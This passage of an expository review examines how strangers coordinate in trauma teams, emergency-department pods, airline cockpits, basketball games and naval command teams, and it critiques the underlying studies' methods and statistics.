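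They began by asking who the leader was, and the answers confused them. Some people named one leader and others two, but most named three: the attending surgeon, who is the most senior; the fellow, who is still in advanced training; and the admitting resident, who is more junior. Staff rarely talked about particular people and instead described what "the attending" or "the fellow" usually does.

Only one of the three actively leads at any moment. The attending can take over from the fellow or the resident, and the fellow can take over from the resident, but nobody can take over from someone more senior. The resident leads when the seniors are away or have handed over the job, sometimes without saying so. A more experienced surgeon may then stand a few feet back and watch in silence. People who have never met can work this way because they know from each person's rank who may take over from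 whom.

Klein and colleagues did not measure whether this arrangement was good for patients. They checked their early conclusions by describing them to staff and asking whether the conclusions were right, which makes it easy for staff to agree. The teams still varied somewhat, and Klein and colleagues traced most of that variation to who the attending was. As one would expect, standard roles seem to have done less to make people predictable in the attending's position, which had the most freedom.

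In *Team Scaffolds*, Valentine and Edmondson (2015) report figures on results from an emergency department they call City Hospital, where nurses, residents and attendings already had clear roles. Each patient's chart lay on a counter until a free nurse took it, then a free resident, then a free attending. Nobody had to wait for a particular colleague, so a doctor might share six patients with six different nurses. Staff later recalled that they often hadn't known who else was treating their patients.

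The hospital then divided the department into four "pods", each with its own beds, computers and queue of patients. A pod usually had one attending, one or two residents and three nurses. The hospital assigned people to pods more or less at random, and their shifts started at different times, so all the staff in a pod could change within five hours. Some people worked together for an hour before introducing themselves. But everyone in a pod could see who else was in it, and they were jointly responsible for its patients.

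| Daily average | Before the pods | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a patient spent in the department | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Colleagues with whom each person shared patients | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Patients shared with each of those colleagues | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Patients treated | 251 | 321 |
| Staff on duty | 75 | 81 |

The data cover six months before the change and a year after it, in 42,595 records that each describe one staff member's day. Patients' stays were still about three hours shorter after Valentine and Edmondson allowed for earlier trends, and the measures of quality they checked did not get significantly worse. The department had the same roles before the change, so the roles alone can't explain the improvement. The pods put each set of roles into a small, visible group with a shared job.

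Valentine and Edmondson attribute 38% of the improvement to people having fewer colleagues to keep track of. This estimate is rough because they adjusted for the day of the week but not for the number of patients each day, and busy days bring both more colleagues and longer waits.

Other hospitals should probably expect a gain of less than three hours. City Hospital had been so slow that a national group comparing emergency departments considered it an outlier, and the study had no comparison hospital. Besides creating pods, the redesign standardised nurses' first assessments, laboratory and X-ray requests and discharge paperwork, and added computer alerts for patients who had stayed too long. The pods also competed to empty their queues, which may have made people work faster but left some less willing to help other pods. The result is good evidence that a department can run well with constantly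 changing groups, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the groups.

### When people arrive with different standards

Standard procedures help only people who have learned the same ones. Degani and Wiener watched crews on more than 200 flights at three US airlines and found that airlines flying the same aircraft often flew it differently. Before take-off, for example, most airlines had pilots enter the direction of the runway in a particular window, but one had them enter the first heading they expected to fly. There were good reasons for both, so they are like two levers in the lever game that give the same reward.

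Some of the differences could be dangerous. At most airlines, only the captain could decide to abandon a take-off. One airline also allowed the first officer to do it when the first officer was flying. If a captain from that airline flew with a first officer from one of the others, and something went wrong on the runway with the first officer flying, the captain might expect the first officer to stop the aircraft while the first officer waited for the captain to decide, because each had learned a different rule.

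Mismatched calls also make it harder to catch errors. Most airlines required a call when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its target altitude, but one also required a call at 2,000 feet. A pilot from that airline who heard no call at 2,000 feet couldn't tell whether a new colleague had lost concentration or had trained elsewhere.

Emergency procedures vary less, because most airlines adopt the aircraft manufacturer's version. But airlines choose their own calls and decide which pilot does which task, and these are what strangers most need to have in common. Pilots from two airlines would therefore probably agree on which switches to move, but might disagree about who should move them and what to say.

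Mergers bring these differences into one company. When Northwest bought Republic in 1986, it acquired the world's largest fleet of DC-9s, which fly with two pilots. Except for a few aircraft bought just before, Northwest had not operated two-pilot aircraft for more than twenty years. When Delta took over Pan Am's shuttle service, one pilot described receiving 135 pages on aircraft differences within a few days, along with about 100 pages of changes to Delta's normal procedures.

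According to Degani and Wiener, an airline that buys another usually imposes its own procedures. This often angers the pilots who came with the acquired fleet, who may well know their aircraft better. But Degani and Wiener thought a shifting compromise would be worse, because constant changes would confuse both groups. Cabin crews face similar problems. Flight Safety Foundation reports that training managers cited the merger of United and Continental when discussing the risks of integrating groups of flight attendants.

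These mergers disrupted the common standard, and the documented effects are confusion, resentment and a great deal of retraining. Degani and Wiener do not blame any accident on a merger, but this offers little reassurance because the authorities try to keep pilots with different training from flying together. According to the FAA's *How Does That Work?*, merging airlines now have to keep operating separately until they qualify for a single operating certificate, and the process can involve revising their manuals and training. This presumably keeps most pilots trained under different procedures out of the same cockpit.

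### When no procedure fits

In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the aircraft lost all its hydraulic systems and therefore its normal controls. The captain asked the flight engineer for the procedure, and he replied, "There is none." The crew found unorthodox ways to control the aircraft, and well over half of the passengers survived the crash landing at Sioux City.

An airline can't write a procedure for every situation, but it can decide in advance who will be in charge when no procedure applies. In the trauma unit, that person is the active leader, whose most important job is to direct the team at moments of choice or uncertainty. One fellow told Klein and colleagues that when a patient is dying and there is no leader, everyone looks around for someone to speak up, and that things start to work as soon as somebody does. Battle drills also leave the leader to make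 quick decisions and give short orders.

A team that knows who decides saves time, but it can still make a bad decision. We also can't infer from Sioux City how often crews improvise successfully, because people remember it for how well the crew did in a situation that looked hopeless.

### What has to be in place beforehand

Strangers can use standard roles and procedures this way only if they have trained for it. City Hospital had all staff work at least one shift in a trial pod before the change. The Army has leaders give complete fire commands in training, so that gunners form the right habits before they have to react to shortened commands in combat.

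Somebody also has to check that people can do what their roles imply. The industry's belief about swapping pilots applies only if the replacement is qualified for the seat. A resident at City Hospital likewise said that a newcomer can fill a clearly defined role without disruption if they know the job.

A shared vocabulary has to be chosen carefully. The FAA wants pilots to use only the phrases in their procedures and checklists, and it advises airlines to write "correct" rather than "right", because "right" can also be a direction. Degani and Wiener describe a button for setting climb power whose name depended on the aircraft's make of engine. For a new aircraft, the manufacturer's engineers labelled the button "Thrust", but its flight instructors thought pilots would find "Climb Power" clearer, and the design team chose that.

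Finally, an authority has to choose the standard and enforce it. CAAP (2023), the Philippine aviation regulator, notes that international rules call for every country to require procedures for each phase of flight. But each airline largely decides the details, so pilots can count on them only within their own company. Where two procedures are equally good, pilots who already know one have little reason to switch, so a common standard is unlikely to emerge unless somebody imposes it.

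## What do the first minutes of talk decide?

Procedures can't settle everything for two pilots who have just met. They must still agree on how to handle that day's weather, for example, and the first officer has to find out whether the captain minds being corrected. Ginnett (1989), in *Behavioral Characteristics of Effective Crew Leaders*, compared how effective and less effective airline captains formed and led their crews on ordinary flights. Ginnett followed the crews from their first briefing through a three-day trip, according to *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination*, a National Academies review of research on crews.

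Independent experts sorted the captains into outstanding and poor leaders. The outstanding captains used the briefing in much the same way. They created a good atmosphere, made it easy for others to speak openly, treated the cabin crew as part of the team and stressed each person's role. The poor captains behaved in various ways, but none brought the crew together as one team. Ginnett could predict from the briefing how well a crew would perform overall.

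This doesn't show that a good briefing causes a good trip. A captain who leads well in the briefing will probably lead well in the air too, so the briefing may just be an early sample of the captain's behaviour. The prediction was also easier than it would normally be, because the study compared very good captains with very bad ones.

Airlines' own ratings also link good briefings to good flights, but they have a similar weakness. The National Academies describe a form that trained observers had used to rate more than 10,000 real or simulated flight segments. At both airlines compared, an excellent briefing was among the four most common reasons for a top rating. But the same observer rated the briefing and the flight, and an observer who admires a crew's flying may remember its briefing as better than it was.

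There is some evidence that early habits last. Zijlstra and colleagues cite a study by Gersick of a project team whose first exchanges, lasting less than a minute, set a pattern that held for half of a 12-week project. A flight crew has much less time than that team had to change its habits.

### What a briefing is for

According to one airline's list of crew skills, in the RAeS Human Factors Group's *Examples of CRM Behavioural Marker systems, as used in industry*, an effective briefing outlines the plan, allocates tasks, sets an open tone and seeks input. Early talk therefore does at least three things. It settles the plan, reveals what each person knows and establishes who may speak up. A captain who simply dictates a clear plan does only the first. The captain won't learn, for example, that the first officer landed at the same airport yesterday and found ice on the runway, and the first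 officer may conclude that the captain doesn't want to know.

Sharing what people know matters because a crew can carry out a plan perfectly and still misunderstand its situation. *Cockpit Resource Management* (Povenmire, 1989) summarises Bolman's work on accidents in which poor crew coordination played a part. In most of them, the pilot misunderstood what was happening even though information that would have corrected the mistake was available. Bolman wanted airlines to train crew members to insist on a check whenever they suspected such a mistake, and to accept one when someone else asked.

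Briefings can also become a ritual. The Flight Safety Foundation describes crews who skipped a required briefing because it seemed irrelevant, and others who dutifully gave it but later found they had talked about the wrong things. It recommends starting with the threats to that particular flight, since people remember best what they hear first. This makes sense for strangers with shared training, who already know the standard parts of the plan.

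### Seventeen minutes before take-off

Zijlstra and colleagues looked more closely at how strangers talk before a flight. They filmed 18 two-person crews in a simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft. The pilots had licences but had never flown as part of a crew, and were taking a university course in how to do so. The researchers randomly assigned one pilot in each crew to fly and the other to be the pilot not flying, the older name for the pilot monitoring. The flight counted for 25% of the course grade, so the students had a reason to take it seriously.

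The analysis covers only the preparation, from the pilots' arrival in the simulator until they received permission to take off. This lasted 17 minutes on average. Two coders divided it into ten-second intervals and marked which of ten kinds of remark each pilot made in each interval, including commands, questions, answers, suggestions and laughter.

Software then searched for recurring sequences. It first looked for pairs of events, such as a question from one pilot and an answer from the other, in which the second followed the first at a fairly constant delay more often than chance would explain. It next looked for larger sequences made of these pairs, and discarded any that were incomplete versions of others. A sequence had to occur at least three times to count. Its complexity was the number of levels at which smaller sequences combined into larger ones.

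An instructor rated each crew after the whole flight. Seven crews met or exceeded the normal standard, and 11 fell below it. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they made any of the ten kinds of remark, though the counts are coarse because three questions within ten seconds count the same as one. Earlier NASA work, by contrast, had found that crews who exchanged more information made fewer errors.

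The crews differed in how their remarks fitted together. The table gives the average per crew. The two measures of variation can fall below zero because they are based on changes in standard deviations. Lower values mean more even exchanges. In a one-sided sequence, the same pilot makes every remark.

| Measure | 11 weak crews | 7 strong crews | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring sequences, counting every repeat | 40.3 | 24.1 | 0.118 |
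| Different recurring sequences | 8.5 | 4.3 | 0.056 |
| Variation in the length of sequences | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.019 |
| Variation in the complexity of sequences | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.018 |
| Different one-sided sequences | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.012 |

Zijlstra and colleagues found more patterned talk in weak crews than in strong ones, though the difference could easily be chance. They had expected the opposite, because patterns make people predictable. The exchanges of strong crews were more even in length and complexity, and less often one-sided.

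Counting repeats, the weak crews produced 75 one-sided sequences, about 6.8 per crew, and the strong crews produced 11, about 1.6 per crew. The pilot not flying produced 58 of the weak crews' sequences, which counts against what the researchers had suspected, that domineering pilots were giving orders from the controls and not letting their partners talk. In 25 of these 58, the pilot not flying asked a question and then answered it, and in another 20 made an observation and then supplied the reply. For example, the pilot not flying might ask which radio frequency they need, hear nothing, and read it out from the chart.

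So the problem seems to have been that the pilot flying didn't respond. That pilot may have been overloaded or inattentive, or the partner may have been too overbearing to let them answer. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because an overloaded pilot needs fewer tasks, while an overbearing partner needs to wait longer for a reply. In each case, the crew lost chances to find out what both pilots knew.

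### How far to trust the 75 and the 11

The paper's counts of one-sided sequences are inconsistent. The text gives 75 for the weak crews and 11 for the strong ones, a total of 86, but the paper's average of 5.72 per crew implies about 103 for the 18 crews. The paper does not explain the difference. One crew also had 25 of these sequences. If the strong crews had only 11 between them, this must have been a weak crew, and it would account for a third of the weak crews' total. Without it, the other ten weak crews would average 5, still about three times the strong crews' average.

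The statistical tests were lenient. They were one-tailed and counted only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. To allow for running five tests, Zijlstra and colleagues required a p of at most 0.02 in each, which keeps the risk of any false positive at about 10%. Keeping that risk at the more usual 5% would require a p of at most 0.01, and none of the tests meets that threshold.

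Another problem is that early talk could affect the ratings directly. One instructor rated each flight after sitting behind the pilots throughout, and the rating included the preparation phase. The checklist rewarded crews for communicating tasks clearly and acknowledging them, so a crew whose questions went unanswered would lose marks even if it flew just as well. To show that early talk predicts later flying, the researchers would have needed a separate rating of the later flying by someone who hadn't heard the early talk.

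Even if the talk predicted the result perfectly, changing the talk might not change the result. A student who finds the preparation difficult has less attention to spare for a partner's questions, and will probably also fly worse an hour later. Teaching that student to answer promptly might not help. Testing this would take an experiment on unanswered questions, and the study is a good reason to run one.

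### Adjusting to a partner

Strangers might also do well because they come to like each other. Kellogg Insight's *A Key Ingredient for Making Teams Soar* (2026) reports a study that compared liking with how well pilots adjust to each other. The 41 pilots flew 203 simulations in 38 different pairings. After each simulation, they rated how much they liked their partner, how positive they felt, and how much they had felt in sync. An instructor separately rated the flight from 1 to 4.

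All three ratings rose with the instructor's score, but when the researchers considered them together, only feeling in sync predicted the score. Pilots who liked each other and felt positive thought they had flown better, but the instructors did not always agree. An article from Michigan Ross, the business school of one of the researchers, credits all three, which fits the simple correlations but not the combined analysis. Povenmire reports a similar finding from research on divers living in an underwater laboratory. Good performance made those crews more cohesive, but efforts to make them more cohesive did not improve their performance.

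The pilots' ratings aren't enough to show that strangers should work on being in sync. The pilots gave them after landing, when they had a fair idea of how the flight had gone, and a good flight may have led them to remember being in sync. Each pairing also flew about five simulations on average, so most of the flights weren't first meetings.

The researchers then compared the ten landings that pilots rated most in sync with the ten they rated least in sync. The pilots who felt most in sync talked more, particularly in commands, observations, suggestions and laughter, and their exchanges were more complex. Zijlstra and colleagues, two of whom (Waller and Phillips) worked on both studies, had found no difference in the amount of talk. The results may differ because the earlier study examined preparation and the newer one examined landings, where pilots have more to react to. The newer study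 also sorted these landings by how the pilots felt, not by how well they flew.

Even talk may not be what a team needs once things go wrong. David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*, studied nine teams of four students who practised resuscitating a simulated patient. They assigned every remark to one of 28 categories, 14 for the leader and 14 for the others, and measured how varied the talk was in each run of about 20 to 26 remarks. The measure was entropy,

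$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of remarks in category $i$. If every remark is an instruction from the leader, the entropy is zero. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when two kinds of remark are equally common and 2 when four are.

The stronger teams spent more time in long, orderly phases but also switched more often between orderly and disorderly ones. In disorderly phases, they kept using standard forms of communication, spoke up and checked on each other. Weaker teams showed less initiative. These findings are only suggestive because there were just nine teams. By the final round, the students had also trained for weeks and were no longer new to the task.

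It also doesn't directly contradict the pilot study. Entropy ignores the order of remarks within a run, so alternating questions and answers score the same as a random mixture. The software used on the pilots looked for that kind of order. A team could therefore talk about many different things, which raises its entropy, and still answer every question.

### Repeating a message back

Information can get lost when questions go unanswered, as happened in the simulator, or when a listener answers but has misheard. Closed-loop communication guards against mishearing. The receiver repeats the message and the sender confirms that the repetition is right, as the American Hospital Association's *Closed-Loop Communication* explains.

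Suppose a doctor calls for 15 milligrams of a drug while an alarm is sounding, and the nurse hears 50. If the nurse says "OK", both believe they understood each other. If the nurse says "fifty milligrams", the doctor can reply "no, fifteen, one-five". The nurse then repeats "fifteen, one-five" and gives the drug only after the doctor says "correct". The exchange takes a few seconds and works between strangers, provided both know the routine.

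The last step is easy to neglect. If the doctor has already turned to somebody else and doesn't listen to the repetition, the nurse's mistake goes uncorrected. The routine also can't catch a mistake in the order itself. If the doctor wrongly asks for 50 milligrams, the nurse will repeat "fifty", the doctor will say "correct", and the patient will get the wrong dose.

Repetition matters most when a message is unexpected or tells somebody not to do something. If noise hides the first two words of "do not proceed", the listener hears an order to proceed. The National Academies make this point about the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed more than 500 people. The radio messages were hard to hear, and a KLM captain began to take off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway.

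Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014), in *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, measured how much it helps newcomers to repeat what they are told. At the start of each of 88 simulations, they gave nurses and anaesthetic assistants facts about a patient. When a crisis developed, the staff called an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the patient. The researchers recorded each mention of a fact and the anaesthetist's response. Anaesthetists who repeated a fact were about eight times more likely to know it than those who gave no verbal response.

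The real effect of repetition is probably smaller, because the anaesthetists chose what to repeat. People tend to repeat what they have heard clearly and consider important, and they would be more likely to remember those things anyway. Randomly assigning the anaesthetists to repeat everything or to respond as they liked would remove this problem.

*Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (2017), by El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues, suggests that the routine may also help teams finish tasks sooner. Repeating things takes time, but a team loses more time if nobody is sure whether a task is under way.

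At least one experiment has changed how people communicate. *Blindfolding Improves Communication in Inexperienced Residents Undergoing ACLS Training* describes a trial that randomly assigned new doctors to resuscitation training with or without blindfolds. People who can't see whether somebody has carried out an order have to rely on being told. Each doctor later led a team in a test, and coders recorded whether the team completed the communication loop, completed part of it or left it open. The blindfold training improved communication. This shows that people can learn to talk differently in a new team, but it is weaker evidence that patients would do better.

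### Who may speak up

A nurse who thinks 50 milligrams is too much has to say so, not just repeat the order. Junior team members often hesitate to be direct. Across four studies, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) found that, regardless of nationality or gender, captains generally preferred commands when they wanted a colleague to act, while first officers mostly hinted. But when American pilots rated different ways of speaking, both captains and first officers favoured those that appealed to the crew as a team over those based on rank.

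Hints are easy to miss. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* recounts that before an Air Florida jet crashed in Washington, its first officer repeatedly gave hedged warnings such as "that don't seem right, does it?", and the captain did not act on them. Some first officers speak up only once. The Flight Safety Foundation describes one who called for the captain to abandon an approach and remained worried, but did not call again and couldn't say why. She had about 2,100 flight hours, while the captain had nearly 14,000 and a reputation among colleagues as a "guru". In a survey of British airline pilots, nearly 40% of first officers said they had held back concerns.

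What a leader says at the start can change this. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) reports an experiment with 55 medical students. The students first learned on a simulator that they must burn tissue before cutting it, then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon used encouraging phrases such as "Your opinion is important" with 28 students, chosen at random, and discouraging ones such as "Do what I say" with the other 27. The surgeon otherwise behaved the same way with both groups, and eventually told each student to cut without burning.

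In the encouraged group, 23 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 (30%) in the discouraged group, a difference of 53 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 30 to 75). Students were randomly assigned to hear the encouraging or discouraging phrases, so differences in their personalities or ability are unlikely to explain the result. The surgeon changed only the words between groups, whereas Ginnett's captains may have been better leaders in many ways.

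Every group in the trial heard either encouraging or discouraging phrases, so the trial can't show whether encouragement helped or discouragement hurt. If most of the gap came from the discouraging phrases, a surgeon who said nothing about questions would do nearly as well as one who invited them. The students had also just learned the rule that the surgeon broke, whereas real mistakes are often less obvious. And a trained first officer may worry less about a captain's opinion than a student does about a surgeon's.

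Experienced crews show a similar association. McKinney and colleagues had observers fly with 19 US Air Force tanker crews on comparable missions. Judges grouped the crews by whether they had stated early on how they wanted to communicate. Crews that had done so communicated better about the task and performed better. One value they stated was precision, such as saying "ten knots slow" instead of saying that the speed is a little off. Another was the captain's willingness to appear fallible, which captains showed by making it clear that the first officer should ask questions. As with Ginnett's captains, those who said such things may also have been better leaders in other respects.

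Much airline training aims to make junior pilots more assertive. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* argues that this has limited effect by itself, because people treat rank as a sign of general competence. In one study it describes, people rated the higher-ranking pilot as better at everything they were asked about, including things unrelated to flying. *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* adds that first officers took more risk after learning that the captain had chosen to land in very risky conditions, and that they needed longer to decide to oppose the captain than to agree. The surgeon's words mattered in the trial because the surgeon had the higher rank.

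### United Flight 232

The best-known example of a captain who wanted other people's ideas is Al Haynes, whose DC-10, United Airlines Flight 232, crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989. McKinney and colleagues later used the flight to draw lessons about communication in swift-starting teams. No procedure covered the loss of all hydraulic power, so Haynes had no special knowledge that the others lacked. In remarks quoted in the encyclopedia article *United Airlines Flight 232*, he said that the four people in the cockpit had 103 years of flying experience between them but not one minute of practice at landing an aircraft in that state, and he asked why he should know more about it than the other three.

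Haynes credited crew resource management, training in how crews communicate, share work and make decisions. He said that until about 1980, airlines had treated the captain as the sole authority and had lost a few aircraft because of it. According to *Microcoding of communications in accident investigation*, a NASA analysis of what the crew said to each other, the captain of United flight 811, which also suffered a catastrophic failure, said the training had contributed significantly too.

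These are the captains' own explanations, and the flight is an imperfect example of strangers in their first minutes. According to an introduction to a talk by Haynes, the plane left Denver at about 2:09 pm and the engine failed at about 3:16, so the crew had already flown together for more than an hour. The plane crashed at 3:59, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I Have Doubts About Making the Airport’*. People may have been willing to offer ideas during those 43 minutes because of the crew's first conversation, their training, or an emergency so unusual that nobody could pretend to know the answer.

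Povenmire wrote in the year of the crash that there were many anecdotes about accidents the training might have prevented, but very little sound evidence that it worked. The National Academies later reported that pilots' attitudes and their behaviour on real flights improved after training.

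## How do players coordinate with new teammates when there is no time to talk?

A basketball player with a defender closing in has no time to ask a teammate even a short question. Yet strangers in a pick-up game, where whoever turns up can play, are often passing to each other within minutes, mostly by watching. Some psychologists think this works because of what players know about the game and each other, while others credit what players can see at that moment. Neither side has much evidence from players who have just met. The closest thing to a controlled test comes from naval officers in a simulator, whom researchers trained to pass on information before anyone asked for it.

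### One pass between strangers

Suppose a woman joins four strangers in a pick-up basketball game. One of them is dribbling in the middle of the court, and she is on the right. She has noticed that he always uses his right hand, so he will probably come towards her side. If she stays put, she will be in his way. Her defender, hoping to intercept a pass, has stepped forward and left a space behind him. She runs through that space towards the basket with her left hand out, and her teammate bounces the ball into her path.

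The player without the ball reads her new teammate's position, speed and preferred side, as well as her defender's feet. *Shared Knowledge or Shared Affordances* (Silva, Garganta and colleagues, 2013) cites basketball research in which the position of a defender's front foot encouraged the attacker to drive to that side. The teammate with the ball has to judge where she is going and how fast. He has never seen her sprint, so his first pass may well land behind her, but his second should be better.

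Her run therefore signals that she wants the ball and shows him how fast she is. A newcomer can make this easier by keeping her first few moves simple, such as running early and in a straight line, or taking an open shot so that the others learn her range. Silva and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people judge each other's physical abilities accurately by watching, so a few such moves may be enough. But opponents are watching too. Regular partners can disguise a run because the passer expects it anyway, but a newcomer who does so may fool her own teammate.

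### Shared knowledge or shared openings

Eccles and Tenenbaum set out the best-known version of the first explanation in 2004. They argue that teammates coordinate through shared mental models of the game, the plan and each other. Practice makes these models more detailed. Talk also helps. Bisbey and colleagues, who draw on this framework, recommend briefings, huddles and coaching to get a team "on the same page". In the pick-up game, the pass worked because both players knew that running behind an over-eager defender is the standard response, and each expected the other to know it.

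Silva and colleagues think the pass worked because both players saw the gap. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", which means an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer to somebody with particular abilities. For example, a quick player can get through a narrow gap that a slow player can't. By running into space, a player creates an opening that a teammate can see and use, and neither has to remember what the other usually does. Silva and colleagues accept that a coach's talk can prepare players before a match, but they deny that this kind of knowledge controls what players do once the ball is moving.

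Silva and colleagues have several objections to the mental-model account. In rugby, with fifteen players on each side, keeping track of who knows what would be an enormous mental burden. Plans also fail mid-play. If opponents block the runs a football team rehearsed for a free kick, the kicker has a second or so to shoot instead. They say nobody has explained how one player's mental model could change that quickly to match another's. They also note that several studies found no significant link between how similar teammates' mental models were and how well the team performed. Bedwell's student teams showed no significant link either.

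Players apparently don't try to follow every teammate, and the objection about mental burden holds only if they do. Bourbousson and colleagues reconstructed what five basketball players had each paid attention to during a match. While playing, each coordinated with only one or two teammates. They could describe what the whole team was doing only when they were out of the game. A newcomer may therefore need to read only one or two strangers at a time. But the study covered a single team, and this kind of research relies on players' own accounts. Silva and colleagues cite the finding to support their case, but they argue elsewhere in the same article that athletes describe their past performances inaccurately.

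Their other evidence comes from measuring movement. Rugby attackers spread further apart as they got closer to the defensive line, and ball carriers timed their passes by the position of the tackler. Semi-professional and amateur footballers who repeated two rehearsed attacks never took up exactly the same positions twice. These findings show that players respond to what they see, but the mental-model account predicts that too. A player who has learned to pass just before the tackle arrives will also time the pass by watching the tackler. To separate the explanations, researchers would need players who see the same things but know different things about their teammates, as in a side with one newcomer.

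### What each predicts for the newcomer

The woman in the pick-up game knows basketball but not her four teammates. If players coordinate through shared knowledge, she should do well in standard situations and badly when the right move depends on a teammate's habits, and hearing about those habits for ten minutes beforehand should help her a lot.

If players coordinate by responding to openings they can see, a newcomer should cope wherever she and the passer can both see the gap, and being told about her teammates should help her much less than playing with them. Silva and colleagues also expect regular teammates to have an advantage, because practice makes players better at noticing what particular people can do. So finding that newcomers do worse at first and then improve would not show whether this explanation is right.

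Both accounts explain the pass described above. Now suppose the defender stands squarely in front of her, leaving the corner and the basket equally open. As in the lever game, she and the passer need to make the same choice. A regular partner may know that she always goes for the basket and so pass before she moves, but a stranger has to wait for her first step. He will probably still get the ball to her, but perhaps half a second later, when the defender has begun to recover.

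The moment of release is therefore worth measuring. If regular partners often release the ball before the receiver moves, they can't be responding to her run and must be relying on something they already know. Silva and colleagues could reply that regular partners have learned to spot a slight shift of weight that a stranger misses. Slow-motion film could partly test this, but if every early pass is counted as a response to an even subtler cue, the theory can't be disproved. The mental-model account can have the same problem when researchers infer that players shared an understanding only because the pass succeeded.

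Both views are probably partly right. Players use what they know to narrow the possibilities to two or three, then choose one based on what they see. A newcomer who missed the rehearsal of the free kick can't play her part in the plan, but she can see that it has failed as soon as anyone else can. Researchers still debate the question. *Team Cognition in Sport*, by Bourbousson and colleagues, presents both views alongside a third, which starts from how players themselves experience the game. In *An Ecological Dynamics theoretical framework for understanding performance, learning and development*, Davids, Chow and Araújo (2026) apply the visible-openings approach to football.

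### Sides put together at short notice

National and all-star teams are an obvious source of evidence because their members normally play for different clubs. *The Making of a Dream Team* takes its title from the most famous one, the US basketball team that won gold at the 1992 Olympics with Michael Jordan, Magic Johnson, Larry Bird and other stars. The team suggests that very good players can play well together without years of practice as a group. But they were so much better than their opponents that they could have won even with much weaker coordination, so their win doesn't show how much coordination they lost by being new to each other.

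Research on replacing team members is more informative, although most of it is old and not about sport. In *Teamwork in multi-person systems*, Paris and colleagues (2000) conclude from it that a team suffers little when it replaces one member with someone equally skilled. Disruption grows with the number of replacements, and changes in central positions probably matter most. That would make sense in basketball if players attend to only one or two teammates, because nearly everyone would have to learn to read a new playmaker. However, Bedwell's teams improved much less after swapping one experienced member, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the general rule.

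Paris and colleagues also separate skills that are useful only in one team, such as knowing a particular teammate's habits, from skills that are useful on any team. They list sports teams among those that need the first kind, and firefighting and medical teams among those that need the second. Pick-up players are an exception because they play a sport but have to rely on skills that work with anybody.

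There is some evidence that teams without a long history adapt better when something unexpected happens. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) compared intact teams with mixed ones, whose members had not worked together for long, and introduced "roadblocks", changes to the task that disrupted their usual way of working. The mixed teams' coordination was more stable, and teams with more stable coordination overcame more roadblocks. One possible reason is that members of a mixed team have fewer habits to abandon. But the difference between the two kinds of team appeared only in a specialised analysis of how coordination changed over time, not in a more traditional one, so the finding is tentative and needs further testing.

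None of this research measures how quickly two players who have just met adjust to each other's movements, or how that changes over their first few games, though this is what matters most to the dispute. Silva and colleagues say that practice makes these adjustments more efficient, but they cite a theory of how experts remember things. A direct test would record how long a player takes to react to a teammate's change of direction, first when the two are strangers and then after each session together.

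### Sending information before anyone asks

Naval teams face a similar problem when they are too busy to ask each other questions. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian passenger plane for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing everyone on board. The US Navy then paid for research on how teams make decisions under stress. As part of that research, Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, trained teams to rely less on requests and more on implicit coordination, in which members anticipate what a colleague needs and provide it without being asked.

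Suppose the officer who monitors radar signals detects one typical of a fighter. If he waits to be asked, the team's leader first has to realise there is something to ask about. If he reports it at once, the leader learns of the danger sooner and doesn't have to send a message asking. Reporting without being asked is the spoken equivalent of running into an open space, and it can work between strangers too, provided their roles are fixed.

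Two theses from the Naval Postgraduate School describe an experiment with twelve teams of five people, nearly all of them military officers. The teams worked in a simulator of a warship's command room, deciding which aircraft and ships in the Arabian Gulf were threats. After some practice, each team completed one busy scenario and one quieter one. Four teams then received no further training. Another four learned to recognise stress in their colleagues, offer help and information without being asked, and change how they coordinated as the workload grew. They watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practised in two more scenarios. The last four had the same training, and their leaders also summarised the situation every three minutes, so that the others needed to report only what didn't fit the summary. All twelve teams then completed another busy scenario and another quiet one.

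Entin and Serfaty found that the training improved teams' performance compared with both their own earlier results and those of untrained teams. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, gives the average ratings from trained observers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Teams | Performance before | Performance after | Teamwork before | Teamwork after |
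|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 3.54 | 4.26 |
| Training plus leader's summaries | 4.69 | 5.52 | 4.56 | 5.42 |

Training seems to have raised scores by roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points, while the untrained teams hardly changed. Green's test for a difference between the three groups gave p = 0.011, but this overstates the evidence because the test treated each team's two final scores as if they came from separate teams, counting 24 results from 12 teams. Even with that inflated count, the trained teams without summaries finished only 0.70 points ahead of the untrained ones, with a standard error of about 0.36, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The teams whose leaders gave summaries had a clearer advantage, but they were already more than a point ahead before any training.

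It is also unclear which part of the training helped. The trained teams learned several things at once and had two more practice runs than the others. Practice probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the untrained teams did no better in their last two scenarios than in their first two. The effect of stress is also uncertain. Serfaty (1996) reports in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* that training helped most under high stress. But Green found no significant effect of stress, and the teams trained without summaries gained more in the quiet scenarios than in the busy ones.

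### Did the better teams ask less?

Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, looked at the messages themselves. Sperry compared the four best teams with the three weakest, whatever training they had received, using what researchers call the anticipation ratio:

$$A = \frac{\text{messages that pass something on}}{\text{messages that request something}}.$$

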